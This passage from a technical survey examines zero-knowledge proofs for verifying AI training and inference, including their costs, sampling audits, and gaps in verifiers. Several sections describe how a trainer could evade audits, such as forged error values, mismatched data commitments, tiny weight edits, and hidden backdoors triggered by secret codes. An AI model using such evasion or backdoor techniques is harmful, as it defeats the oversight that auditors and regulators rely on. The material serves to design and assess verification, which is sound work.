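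The two sets of measurements also differ on how long an auditor needs to check a proof. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Liao and colleagues report 2.2 seconds, while the later tests took 40 seconds with 2,048 tokens and 12 seconds with only 64. The difference would matter to an auditor who had to check thousands of separate proofs.

### Where the time goes

The same tests show how the work changes with the length of the input. These are the times for one adapter step of the 7-billion-parameter model:

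| Part of the work | 64 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the commitments to the weights | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Opening the commitments to intermediate values | 6.2 s | 54.6 s |
| Recomputing the model in field arithmetic | 1.4 s | 40 s |
| Lookups, sumchecks and the rest | 19 s | 147 s |
| Total | 38 s | 253 s |

The proof's work on the weights stays the same for any input length, because the model's weights are the same. Almost all the other work grows with the input, because a longer input produces more intermediate values for the proof to cover. In ordinary training, the chip can discard these values as soon as it has used them.

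Field arithmetic increases the computation needed for each of these values. AI chips are fast because they contain special units for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. VeriLoRA works with numbers of about 254 bits, and multiplying two of these takes many smaller multiplications. Most proof software does these on the chip's ordinary integer units and doesn't use the special units. Newer proof systems use numbers of 31 to 64 bits, and researchers have recently begun to run parts of proofs on the special units.

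Memory mainly limits which models a trainer can produce proofs for. VeriLoRA handles one layer at a time, but proving a training step of a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens still needed up to 56 GB at once. That is too much for a 40 GB chip, but an 80 GB chip finished the proof in 327 seconds. Moving data between memories took at most 8% of the proving time in the systems where *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* could measure it.

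The work of proving is spread over several kinds of operation, so speeding up one of them has a limited effect on the total time. One research group made sumcheck about eight times as fast on a graphics chip, but the complete proof became only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast. Special-purpose chips might do better, but of 20 hardware designs that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reviews, only three had been tested on neural networks, all of them for images.

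### Progress in proving inference

Proofs of inference, which show that a particular finished model produced a given answer, have improved much faster. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

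In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic and industry partners released FlashProve. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 chip proved about 110 tokens per second. That is more than 40 times zkLLM's rate, although zkLLM ran on an A100, which is a slower chip.

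FlashProve needed about 72 times as much chip time per token as eight H100s serving the same model normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. A proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 MB and took 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

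Training would be harder to prove at this speed. Inference needs only a forward pass, while full training also needs a backward pass, which has two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. Training also needs higher numerical precision so that rounding does not erase small updates.

Full training also requires new commitments at every step, because every weight changes, as do the optimizer's running averages. FlashProve, by contrast, commits to a model's weights once, which takes 39 minutes, and can then use the commitment for about 16 million requests. Liao and colleagues needed 232 seconds to commit to the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on one chip. If the 24 chips in the example run each worked at that speed and split the work perfectly, this would take about 10 seconds per step, as long as the training step itself. Committing to the two running averages as well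 would bring the total to about 30 seconds.

Large batches reduce this problem. Each step of the example run processes about 2.4 million tokens with the same weights, so nearly all the proving work would go into the intermediate values for those tokens, and little into the commitment to the weights.

### What a full proof of the example run would take

If proving takes 1,000 times the computation of training, proving the example run on its own 24 chips would take about 32 years. The VeriLoRA measurements give a similar estimate. Each step of the run contains about 1,170 sequences of 2,048 tokens. At 253 seconds per sequence, 24 chips would need 3.4 hours to prove a step and 39 years to prove the whole run. This estimate leaves out the extra work of proving updates to all the weights, but the chips in the example run are faster than the A100 used in the VeriLoRA tests.

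The ratio is far higher for general-purpose systems, which can prove the execution of any ordinary program. On the blog of Succinct, a company that develops such systems, the cryptographer Rothblum puts it between 10,000 and a million.

| Proving work compared with training | Where the ratio comes from | Time on the same 24 chips | Chips needed to finish in 11.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72–94 | FlashProve, for inference | 2.3–3 years | 1,700–2,300 |
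| 1,000 | Round number for adapter training | 32 years | 24,000 |
| 500,000 | Middle of the range for general-purpose systems | 16,000 years | 12 million |

The first row is optimistic, since nobody has proved training at FlashProve's ratio. All the rows are also based on the assumption that the work grows in proportion to the number of steps. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that this growth is unavoidable for any method that proves the entire training process, which is why some researchers prove a property of the finished model instead.

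The trainer can finish the proof sooner by using more chips. Training steps have to run in order, but after the run, the trainer has the weights from every checkpoint and can prove different segments at the same time. It could give each of the 1,000 segments to a separate group of chips, which would start from the saved checkpoint, recompute the 100 steps and prove each one. If the model was trained in whole numbers, the recomputed steps would match the original exactly, so the trainer would not have to save the weights after every step.

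The trainer would also have to combine the proofs differently than in Kaizen, where each proof includes the previous one and so can't be finished before it. The trainer could instead merge neighboring proofs in pairs and then merge the results the same way, as in a Merkle tree.

Adding chips does not reduce the total work. The example run uses about 6,700 chip-hours, so a proof that takes 1,000 times as many would use 6.7 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $13,000 and the proof $13 million. The proof would take as much chip time as training a model at the EU threshold of 10^25 operations.

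For models near that threshold, the number of chips becomes the obstacle. Training such a model in 30 days would take more than 9,000 chips like those in the example run, and proving that training in the same time would take more than 9 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that verifying the most advanced training should add less than 10% to the work. Even FlashProve's ratio of 72 is more than 700 times that limit.

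### When the verifier misses something

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adapts a proof of training for a bank that suspects a company of training a model on the bank's customer records. The bank commits to its records, and the company proves each training step. A second proof shows an auditor which of the company's training examples are among the bank's records, without revealing any of them. For simple models with up to 23 inputs, each step took about 3 seconds to prove and half a second to check.

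While working on this system, Sharma found that the verifier for linear regression did not check that the error used in each step was the difference between the model's answer and the correct one. In the one-weight network, the model's answer is 6 and the correct answer is 10, so the error is −4 and the new weight is 3.8. A trainer could instead enter −10 as the error, making the gradient −20 and the new weight 5, and all the other equations would still hold. By choosing the error, the trainer could reach any weight while claiming to have trained on the declared example.

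Sharma added the check. Tests with honest trainers could not have exposed the mistake, because an honest trainer always enters the correct error. Finding such gaps requires trying to cheat the verifier or comparing it with the full list of equations.

The system has a second gap. The company commits to its training data in two forms, one for the training proof and the other for the comparison with the bank's records. The protocol does not ensure that both contain the same data, so a company could train on stolen records and submit harmless ones for the comparison. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

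Larger systems have had similar problems. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured a reworked public version of zkLLM and also tested it with faulty data. The software rejected corrupted intermediate values and incomplete weight files, but it still accepted the proof when only the values of the weights were changed. The code did not tie those values to the claim, so an auditor using this version could not have known which model the proof was about.

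Anthropic and its partners tried to prevent such mistakes in FlashProve by writing a second, slower verifier in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Lean confirms that this verifier accepts only claims covered by the system's soundness theorem. The fast verifier for everyday use agreed with it on every test proof, which is strong evidence that the two behave the same way, but they could still differ on some other proof. Pogorelec adds that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so people still have to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally checked in this way. A mistake in it could not make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the secrets that the proof should hide.

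## Committing to every step and proving a random sample

Proving every step of the example run would take about a thousand times as much computation as the training itself. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that avoids most of this work. The trainer hashes every step as it trains, which takes little computation, and makes zero-knowledge proofs only for the parts the auditor picks. This is the commit-and-challenge method with a proof in place of the re-run, so the auditor never sees the weights or the data. The design covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. The designers have measured some of its parts but have not built the whole system.

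### What the trainer records

Before the run, the trainer writes a training specification, a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It lists the operations in every layer with their dimensions, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, how they exchange results, the optimizer, and the seeds used to select batches and make other random choices. A public program checks the specification and rejects any operation that is not on a fixed list.

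The specification stays private, and the auditor sees only its hash. The same checking program works for every model because it takes the specification as a secret input. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, an outsider could infer only the number of layers and the model's approximate size. In earlier systems such as zkDL, both sides had to know the model's design.

The protocol then runs as follows:

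1. The trainer publishes one hash that covers the specification, the Merkle root of the data set and the Merkle root of the initial weights. The auditor publishes a commitment to a secret random number, the audit seed.
2. At every step, the chips hash six tables of values in each layer: its input, its output and four tables from the attention calculation. The trainer publishes the roots in a hash chain, together with a root for the new weights.
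3. The trainer stores the weights from the most recent steps, for example the last 100, and deletes older ones.
4. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain, which freezes the record.
5. The auditor reveals the seed. A fixed rule turns it into a list of steps, layers and individual entries, and the trainer has to prove that these are correct.

Each link in the chain has the form

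link_t = H(link_{t−1} ∥ root_t ∥ traffic_t ∥ t)

where root_t covers the values recorded at step t, and traffic_t is a tag computed by a device that watches the network between the servers. The auditor commits to the seed in advance so that it cannot choose its targets after studying the record.

If the trainer deletes old weights, it can no longer open most steps when the sample is drawn at the end. One solution is to keep ordinary checkpoints and regenerate the chosen steps from them, which works because the design requires deterministic training. For the example run, this would take the 98 TB of checkpoints already counted and up to 17 minutes of computation per chosen step. The other solution is to divide the run into windows, each with its own seed, and have the trainer answer all challenges about a window before deleting its data. The security calculation covers only a single draw at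 the end, and the designers say its figures do not carry over to windows. In both versions, a trainer that cannot produce a requested value fails the audit, because otherwise it could claim to have lost any value that would expose it.

### Three kinds of proof

The trainer makes a genesis proof at the start of the run. After the trainer publishes its commitments, the auditor picks random examples from the committed data set. The trainer runs one full step on these examples from the committed initial weights. It then proves that the examples belong to the data set, that the step followed the specification, and that the resulting weights are the first in the chain.

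The genesis proof does not show where the initial weights came from, so a trainer could start from a secretly trained model and still pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave fixing this to a later extension, which would need exact public rules for generating, rounding and storing the initial weights.

Step proofs cover later parts of the run. The auditor can ask for a proof of a single operation, the forward or backward pass through one layer, several layers in a row, or a whole step.

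The third proof enforces limits that the trainer declared before the run. A trainer might promise to stay below a total number of operations, to use no reinforcement learning, or to keep the share of documents flagged by a public classifier below some level. For the number of operations, every step proof carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, with F(t) ≤ the declared maximum

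If each step of the example run counts as 10^17 operations, a limit of 10^22 allows 100,000 steps. The trainer could not produce a valid proof for step 100,001.

The total comes from the specification, not from a counter on the chips, so it covers only the declared training steps. For example, it would leave out the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which can count toward the EU threshold.

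A trainer that wants to stay under a compute limit would have to understate the size of the model, the amount of data or the number of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that each of these is easy to detect:

- If the model has wider layers than declared, its committed weights do not have the declared shape.
- If it has more layers than declared, the output of the last declared layer does not lead to the recorded error and gradients.
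- If the trainer uses extra data, some batches do not match the committed data set. With α times as much data as declared, Q random checks of the input miss the fraud with a probability of α^−Q. Seven checks are enough to detect twice the declared data with 99% confidence, and 49 checks are enough for 10% extra.
- If the trainer runs extra steps, the network devices count more exchanges between servers than the chain has links.

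The designers estimate that these checks would cost $15,000–25,000 for a model with 405 billion parameters. The first two checks only test whether the committed record matches the specification, so a trainer that committed to a genuine small run while training a larger model elsewhere would pass both.

### Why checking supplied values takes less work

The trainer makes its proofs with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a general-purpose system that can prove a program ran correctly. Running the training program inside it would be far too slow, so the virtual machine runs only the checking program. When the auditor challenges a step, the trainer repeats that step on its ordinary chips, outside the virtual machine, and gives the intermediate values to the checking program as hints.

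The checking program verifies these hints. For a sampled entry in a matrix product, it first uses Merkle paths to confirm that the row of inputs, the column of weights and the entry itself match the commitment. It then multiplies the row by the column and compares the result with the entry.

Hints let the program check one entry in layer 60 without first computing the 59 layers below it. The program takes the committed input of layer 60 as given, and checks lower layers separately only if the sample includes them.

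Most of the saving comes from sampling, because checking every entry of a matrix product takes as many multiplications as computing it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their estimates on Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. For 2,048 tokens, one of its matrix products has about 34 million entries. The program checks 4,605 of them, or about one in 7,300. It also uses precompiles, which are ready-made sets of equations for common operations. Proving one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations with a precompile, compared with about 1,000 processor cycles in the virtual machine's ordinary software. Together, sampling and precompiles reduce the work by a factor of about 80,000.

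Ordinary sumcheck would be even more efficient because it tests a whole matrix product at once, but it needs exact arithmetic and would reject the chips' rounded results. The designers hope that the approximate version by Bitan and colleagues will one day cut their main proving overhead by a factor of 10 to 100.

### Proving the chip's own arithmetic

Unlike most proofs of training, this design is meant to cover the floating-point operations that the chips performed. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa (its significant digits). All three can be written as whole numbers, so equations can handle them.

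In the one-weight network, the forward pass multiplies 3 by 2. In bfloat16, which keeps eight binary digits, 3 is 192 × 2^−6 and 2 is 128 × 2^−6. The equations multiply 192 by 128 and add the exponents, which gives 24,576 × 2^−12, or 6. Other equations cover adding the product to a running total and rounding the result.

These equations must round exactly as the chip does, but the version used for the cost estimates does not. It adds one product at a time and rounds each total to the nearest 32-bit floating-point number. Tests in *Hawkeye* showed that NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100, add 16 products and the running total in one operation, then cut off the excess digits. Suppose the running total is 16,777,216, the next product is 3 and the rest are zero. The exact sum, 16,777,219, does not fit in 32-bit floating point. The equations would require 16,777,220, but the H100 would produce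 16,777,218, so an honest trainer would fail the check.

Other chips behave differently. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) found that for 16-bit inputs the V100 adds 4 products at a time and the A100 adds 8. NVIDIA's documentation calls the order and rounding "unspecified", according to *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025), so researchers have to work them out by experiment.

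The mismatch is probably fixable. *Hawkeye* reproduced 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices bit for bit on an ordinary processor. Khattak and Mikaitis refined their models of chips from the V100 to the newer B200 until the models matched the hardware in large random tests. Such tests can still miss rare cases, because even 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers allow about 10^77 different inputs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include the rounding rule in the specification and list equations for different chips as an open problem. Nobody has yet written the correct equations for the H100, so it is unknown whether each multiplication will need more or fewer than 90 of them.

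### How small a change can escape

If a trainer changes a share f of the entries in a table and the auditor samples k of them at random,

P(miss) = (1 − f)^k

With 4,605 samples, a change to 1% of entries escapes with a probability of 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. Smaller changes are much harder to catch:

| Share of entries changed | Caught by 4,605 samples | Samples needed to catch it 99% of the time |
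|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost certainly | 460 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 37% | 46,000 |
| One in a million | 0.5% | 4.6 million |

The designers plan to sample only 500 entries of the attention output, because each takes much more work to check. A change to 1% of the output's entries would escape detection 0.7% of the time, and a change to 0.1% would escape 61% of the time.

Most ways of saving money change a large share of the entries. A trainer that skips a step, uses the wrong learning rate or computes in a lower-precision number format gets almost every value in some table wrong, so a few samples will expose it. Swapping training examples is also fairly easy to detect. A batch in the example run contains about 1,170 sequences, so replacing one changes about 0.09% of the first layer's input. An auditor who samples 4,605 entries from that table will catch the swap 98% of the time.

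Direct edits to the weights can be much smaller. A trainer that alters 7,000 of the 7 billion weights has changed one in a million, and 4,605 samples would almost always miss the edit. The calculations after the edit can all be correct, so the later tables contain no errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that the smallest change a cheat could benefit from is still unknown.

To catch a false step, the auditor must also choose that step to check. If it fully checks 1,000 of the 100,000 steps in the example run, it has a 1% chance of choosing any particular one. If the trainer falsified 1,000 steps, the chance of choosing none of them is 0.004%. The designers accept this limit and call the method "detection-grade", meaning that it catches widespread cheating but not a single well-placed false step.

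They also relate the approach to the PCP theorem, a result in theoretical computer science showing that a proof can be rewritten so that reading a few random places is enough to check it. This works because the rewriting spreads any error over a large part of the proof. The tables in a training record have no such redundancy, so a small random sample can miss a single false entry.

If training is deterministic, an auditor who could re-run the chosen step would catch even a single changed bit. The sampled proof gives up this certainty to keep the model and data secret. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also samples from records committed in advance, but it prefers to re-run the work on isolated machines and calls zero-knowledge proofs a "tentative plan B".

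### What the links between steps add

The hash chain exposes any change to the weights between steps. The trainer also cannot show the auditor one set of weights for a chosen step and continue the run with a different set.

The links do not test the arithmetic within a step. Suppose the correct result of a step in the one-weight network is 3.8, but the trainer records 4.5 as both the end of that step and the start of the next. The hashes would match, and the trainer could compute every later step correctly from 4.5, so only a proof of the false step would expose the change.

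Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue by induction that the links form a chain from the initial weights to the final ones. That argument is complete only if the trainer proves every step. They mention a possible extension that would use recursive proofs to cover every step, but it would require much of the work that sampling avoids.

### The cost at 405 billion parameters

The designers estimate that their method would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

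| Part of the work | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Projected for an optimized program; a simpler one added 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing weights from 100 steps | 81 TB, less than 0.1% | Calculated at 2 bytes per weight |
| Proofs for 10,610 challenges | $326,000, or about 0.3% | Calculated from assumed proving speeds |

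The largest item is therefore a measurement from a much smaller model, whose layers were not split across chips. The hashing estimate includes only forward-pass values, but checking the backward pass also requires hashing gradients.

The 81 TB covers only the low-precision weights. Proving the optimizer's update also requires its running averages and the more precise copy of the weights. At the 14 bytes per parameter assumed for the example run, storing all of this for 100 steps would take 567 TB. If each step takes one second, as the designers assume elsewhere, the trainer would have to write 810 GB per second for the low-precision weights alone.

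The estimates of proof time and cost depend on two unmeasured assumptions: 90 equations for each multiplication and addition, and a million equations proved per second on each chip. The designers say the first figure could be from 50 to 150 and the second may be optimistic. At these rates, checking one operation would take up to 20 seconds on 1,024 chips and cost $12, while checking a whole step would take seven hours and cost $14,000. In the example run, checking one matrix product with rows of 4,096 numbers would take about 70 seconds on the 24 chips.

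The low proof cost and the high detection rate come from different audits. The $326,000 plan proves only ten whole steps, along with 10,000 checks of single operations and 600 checks of one or more layers. Reducing the chance of missing 1,000 false steps to 0.004% requires proving 1,000 whole steps, which would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget.

That plan would easily catch a trainer that falsified every operation in 1% of steps, because about 100 of the single-operation checks would fall on false steps. But each step contains about 2,600 matrix products. If the trainer falsified only one product in each of those 1,000 steps, and the auditor spread its checks evenly, the whole plan would miss the fraud about 83% of the time.

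The proof estimate is also for a step that processes only 2,048 tokens. Each entry in a weight gradient is a sum with one term per token, so larger batches take longer to check. With 2.4 million tokens per step, as in the example run, proving a whole step of the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 35 times as long. The auditor could instead check only part of each batch, but would then be more likely to miss a change.

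Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say their overhead is about 100,000 times lower than an earlier estimate for zero-knowledge training. Much of that difference comes from proving only a small sample of steps, so it does not mean that proving a complete run now takes 100,000 times less computation.

### Has anyone proved backpropagation at this scale?

The designers think the riskiest part of their plan is the zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward pass that computes the gradients. They write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with a million parameters or more, and that a negative result would force them to redesign the protocol.

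Taken literally, the claim is wrong. Kaizen, from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, and zkDL, by Sun and colleagues, had both already covered the backward pass for networks with 10 million parameters. The designers cite zkDL.

Their detailed description of the problem is narrower. They want a proof of training for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in which every gradient matches the chip's floating-point result bit for bit. None of the earlier systems meets that standard. Kaizen and zkDL proved training for other kinds of network. Liao and colleagues proved it for transformers, but only for training adapters. The six provers that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured in November 2026 all converted models to whole-number or fixed-point form first.

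The claim is therefore reasonable if it refers to exact floating-point training of a transformer. Given earlier work, backpropagation itself is unlikely to pose a fundamental obstacle, since the backward pass consists mostly of the same kind of matrix multiplications as the forward pass. No one has yet tested whether the equations can reproduce a chip's rounding throughout a full training step without requiring too much computation.

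### The 36-month estimate and the excluded cases

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept is possible within about 36 months, or by around mid-2029. They expect specially designed verification chips to take six to ten years. Their schedule depends on simultaneous progress on the backpropagation proof, a faster deterministic attention program with less than 5% overhead on long sequences, and a reliable way to match network traffic to the committed values.

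Another difficulty is that chips occasionally produce a wrong value without reporting a fault, about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A run of 10 million chip-hours would contain roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors. An honest trainer could not reproduce the value it had committed to if the auditor picked an affected step, and a dishonest trainer could blame deliberate changes on faulty hardware.

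The basic design also excludes several common ways of training:

- **Mixture-of-experts models** send each token through only a few specialized parts of the network. The choice depends on the data, so the trainer would also have to record and prove it. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 already work this way.
- **Reinforcement learning** would require the trainer to prove that the committed model and random seeds produced the attempts used for training, and that the scores are correct. The designers suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks that a simple program can score.
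- **Training across several data centers** may use network links that belong to different organizations, so the auditor may not be able to observe all of them.

Work on the design continues, with a narrower first goal of proving limits on the computation used in pre-training. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a grant proposal by one of the designers, describes the most likely failure as finding no protocol that is both secure and affordable. Even then, the researcher expects to map the trade-off between cost and security, and perhaps to prove that some combinations are impossible.

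## Proving a property of the finished model instead of the run

Proving the training computation takes work that grows with the length of the run, even if the trainer proves only a fixed share of the steps. A trainer can avoid this by committing to the finished weights and proving something about them, such as how well the model predicts a given text. That takes the same time after a hundred training steps as after 100,000, but it answers a different question:

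- **Proof of a procedure:** W = Train(D, s). The committed weights W are the result of running the declared training on the committed data D with the random seed s.
- **Proof of an outcome:** P(W) = v. The committed weights have some property P, with the value v.

The second statement is true of every training history that ends in weights with that property.

### Proving a test score

*zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, describes a proof of an outcome for language models. It works as follows:

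1. The auditor fixes the measure, such as the model's loss on a text, and the range of scores it will accept. The trainer turns the model's architecture and the measure into a public set of equations.
2. The trainer commits to the finished weights.
3. The auditor picks the test text and sends it to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on the text and proves the score, using sumcheck and lookups.
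5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the score is in the agreed range.

The proof establishes that

v = L(f_θ(S))

where θ is the committed weights, S the test text, f the model's computation, L the measure and v the score. The weights stay secret, but the auditor has to know the architecture.

The auditor can also test fairness by comparing the model's loss on two groups of texts. An unusually low loss on one passage suggests that the model has memorized it. Loss can also distinguish a specialized model from a general one. *zkLLMPoT* cites earlier experiments in which extra training on biomedical text lowered the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who required a loss below 1.1 would have rejected the original model.

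On one A100 chip with 512 tokens of test text, proving took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller models took 138–206 seconds, but a trainer has to do this only once per model. At the same rate, committing to the 7-billion-parameter model in the example run would take roughly 15 minutes.

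These figures cover only the main operations, not a complete proof. The researchers timed the operations separately on artificial numbers, estimated some of the times from other measurements, and added up the results. The proof also applies to a whole-number copy of the weights, so a customer who receives the floating-point model has to trust that it performs about the same as that copy.

The work still grows with the amount of test text. If a 512-token passage took 100 seconds, a test with 1,000 such passages would take one chip 28 hours. That is far less than the 32 years that proving every step of the example run might take on 24 chips.

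### Why a score does not reveal the training

The proof doesn't show how the model was trained, even though the "PoT" in the name stands for "proof of training". Suppose the auditor requires a loss below 2.2 on newly written news articles. One trainer carries out the declared 100,000 steps on the declared data, and its model scores 2.1. Another downloads an open model with the same architecture, fine-tunes it for a day on pirated books and claims to have done the same 100,000 steps. Its model also scores 2.1. Both trainers can produce a valid proof, so both pass.

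A longer test might tell these two models apart, but no test of the finished model can distinguish training runs that end in the same weights, such as the runs on (2, 10) and (1, 11) in the one-weight network.

*zkLLMPoT* states that its proof leaves out backpropagation and is not a general guarantee of a model's safety or origin. The score's value as evidence of quality also depends on the test. Committing to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text stops the trainer from fitting them to that text, but if the auditor always uses the same public benchmark, the trainer can train on it before committing.

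### First proving the training, then answering questions

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, combine both kinds of proof in a system called ZkAudit. The trainer first commits to every training example and proves every training step, starting from random weights or a public pre-trained model. An auditor can later send a question as a function F. The trainer publishes the answer, F(data, weights), with a proof that F was computed on the same data and weights as in the training proof.

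ZkAudit thus proves both that the committed weights came from the declared training on the committed data and that F gives the published answer. This lets a rightsholder ask whether any training picture closely resembles one of theirs. If the answer is no, the first proof shows that the trainer didn't secretly use such a picture during the run. But if the run started from a public pre-trained model, that model could have been trained on such a picture.

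The first part takes as much work as other step-by-step proofs. For a small image classifier, proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that proving a complete fine-tuning run would cost at least $282 if the model's accuracy had to stay within 1% of what ordinary training achieves.

Most later questions are much cheaper to answer. Comparing about 1,000 flower pictures with a rightsholder's work cost $108. A user of a film recommender might suspect that the provider is hiding a particular film. Estimating that film's rank to within 5 percentage points cost $0.42, and to within 1 point cost $10.59. But finding out how the recommendations would change if the training had been different cost $8,456, because the trainer had to prove a second training run.

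The auditor still needs separate proofs that the committed data are authentic and that the trainer prepared them correctly. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against poisoned data, though it does take the order of the examples from public randomness so that a trainer can't use the order to plant a hidden behavior. Each answer to an auditor's question also reveals some information, so a trainer may refuse a question that would expose its data.

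The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more specialized system called Confidential-PROFITT. It proves that a trainer followed a fairness rule while building a decision tree, without revealing the tree or the data.

### Tying answers to an authorized data set

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, want to show that a model's answer comes from a model trained on authorized data, without proving the training steps. Suppose a hospital signs a record that contains the root of a hash tree over its patient data. A provider fine-tunes a model on these data and uses it to answer a doctor's question. With the answer, the provider sends a proof of four facts:

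- The hospital signed the committed record.
- The committed weight changes equal the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights.
- The provider calculated a check value for each layer correctly. To do so, it multiplied the layer's weight changes by numbers derived from the random values in its commitments, and added up the products.
- A published hash combines the committed record, the question and the answer.

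None of these facts shows that the provider trained on the hospital's data. In the one-weight network, suppose the hospital signed a record for the example (2, 10), but the provider trained on (1, 5) instead. The weight goes from 3 to 3.2, a change of 0.2. If the derived number is 7, the check value is 1.4, and the proof is valid. Honest training would have changed the weight by 0.8 and given a check value of 5.6, and that proof would also be valid. The hash doesn't show that the model produced the answer either, since an employee could have written it by hand.

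Namazi and colleagues say their system gives strong statistical evidence that the provider trained the model on the claimed data, but their soundness theorem does not support this. Under the theorem, a proof is forged only if it relies on a record that the authority never signed, so the theorem does not cover a provider that holds a genuine record but trains on other data.

The paper suggests combining its system with proofs of training and inference. Those proofs would have to establish the most important part of the claim, that the provider trained the model on the hospital's data and used that model to produce the answer. Until someone adds them, the doctor has to trust the provider on both points.

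The system's speed is also unclear. In one test, making a proof took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds, but a comparison with other systems puts the time at 122 seconds.

### Proving that fine-tuning changed only what it was allowed to

Sometimes an auditor already trusts a base model and only wants to limit what a later trainer does to it. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, prove that

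W* − W₀ ∈ F

where W₀ is the base model, W* the fine-tuned model and F the set of permitted changes. They cover three kinds of limit, which an auditor can set separately for each block of weights:

- **Size:** the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most ε.
- **Rank:** the changes form a matrix of rank r or less, as they do when someone trains a LoRA adapter of that rank.
- **Number:** at most k weights have changed.

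The rank test turns the changes into a polynomial. Take a matrix of changes with the rows (2, 4) and (3, 6). Its rank is 1, because the second column is twice the first. If X marks the second row and Y the second column, then

2 + 3X + 4Y + 6XY = (2 + 3X)(1 + 2Y)

The trainer commits to both sides, and the auditor compares them at a random point. At X = 5 and Y = 7, both sides equal 255. If the trainer had secretly changed the 6 to a 7, the left side would be 290. No other pair of factors could match the changed left side at every point, so in a large field a random point would almost certainly expose the change. For rank 8, the trainer supplies eight such products and the auditor checks their sum.

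Shang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with rank-8 adapters, then made a proof for the whole model in 6.2 minutes on one processor core. The proof was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the weight changes, and took 10.5 milliseconds to check. These times come from a prototype that only simulated the polynomial commitments, so a real system could perform differently.

In 500 trials of each of three kinds of cheating, the tests caught every rank-16 change declared as rank 8 and every change to 500 weights declared as affecting only 100.

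Their result for the size limit is harder to believe. They report catching 498 of 500 changes (99.6%) that were 1.5 times the permitted size. The test adds up all the changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this 40 times, and rejects the model if any total is too large. According to their formula, the cutoff is about 4.4 times the permitted size, so a change 1.5 times the permitted size would produce a total above it in only about 13% of trials.

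Even a perfect test would limit only the weights. A trainer might still be able to plant a backdoor with a rank-8 adapter, and the proof does not show which data the trainer used. Shang and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model's behavior as well. The auditor must also trust the base model, because a backdoor already in it could survive a permitted change.

### When an outcome is enough

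If a rule or contract is about the finished model, an auditor can rely on a proof of that model's properties. For example, a customer who orders a model with a certain score on medical text may not care how the provider achieved it. A proof about the finished model is not enough for rules about training, because the weights contain no reliable record of how the model was trained.

| What the auditor wants to know | Is a proof about the finished model enough? |
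|---|---|
| Does the model reach the promised score? | Yes, if the test text is new and representative |
| Did fine-tuning change only what the auditor allowed? | Yes, for the weights, if the base model is the agreed one |
| Did the trainer complete all 100,000 steps? | No, because a model trained for 60,000 steps may also pass |
| Did training stay below a compute limit? | No, because the weights do not record the number of operations |
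| Did the trainer leave out a certain book? | No, because a model can train on a book without memorizing it |
| Is the model free of hidden behavior? | No, because the test may never trigger it |

Suppose a backdoor responds only to one eight-letter code. There are about 209 billion possible codes, so an auditor who tried a million of them would have about a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding the right one. On text without the code, the model could score exactly as well as one without the backdoor.

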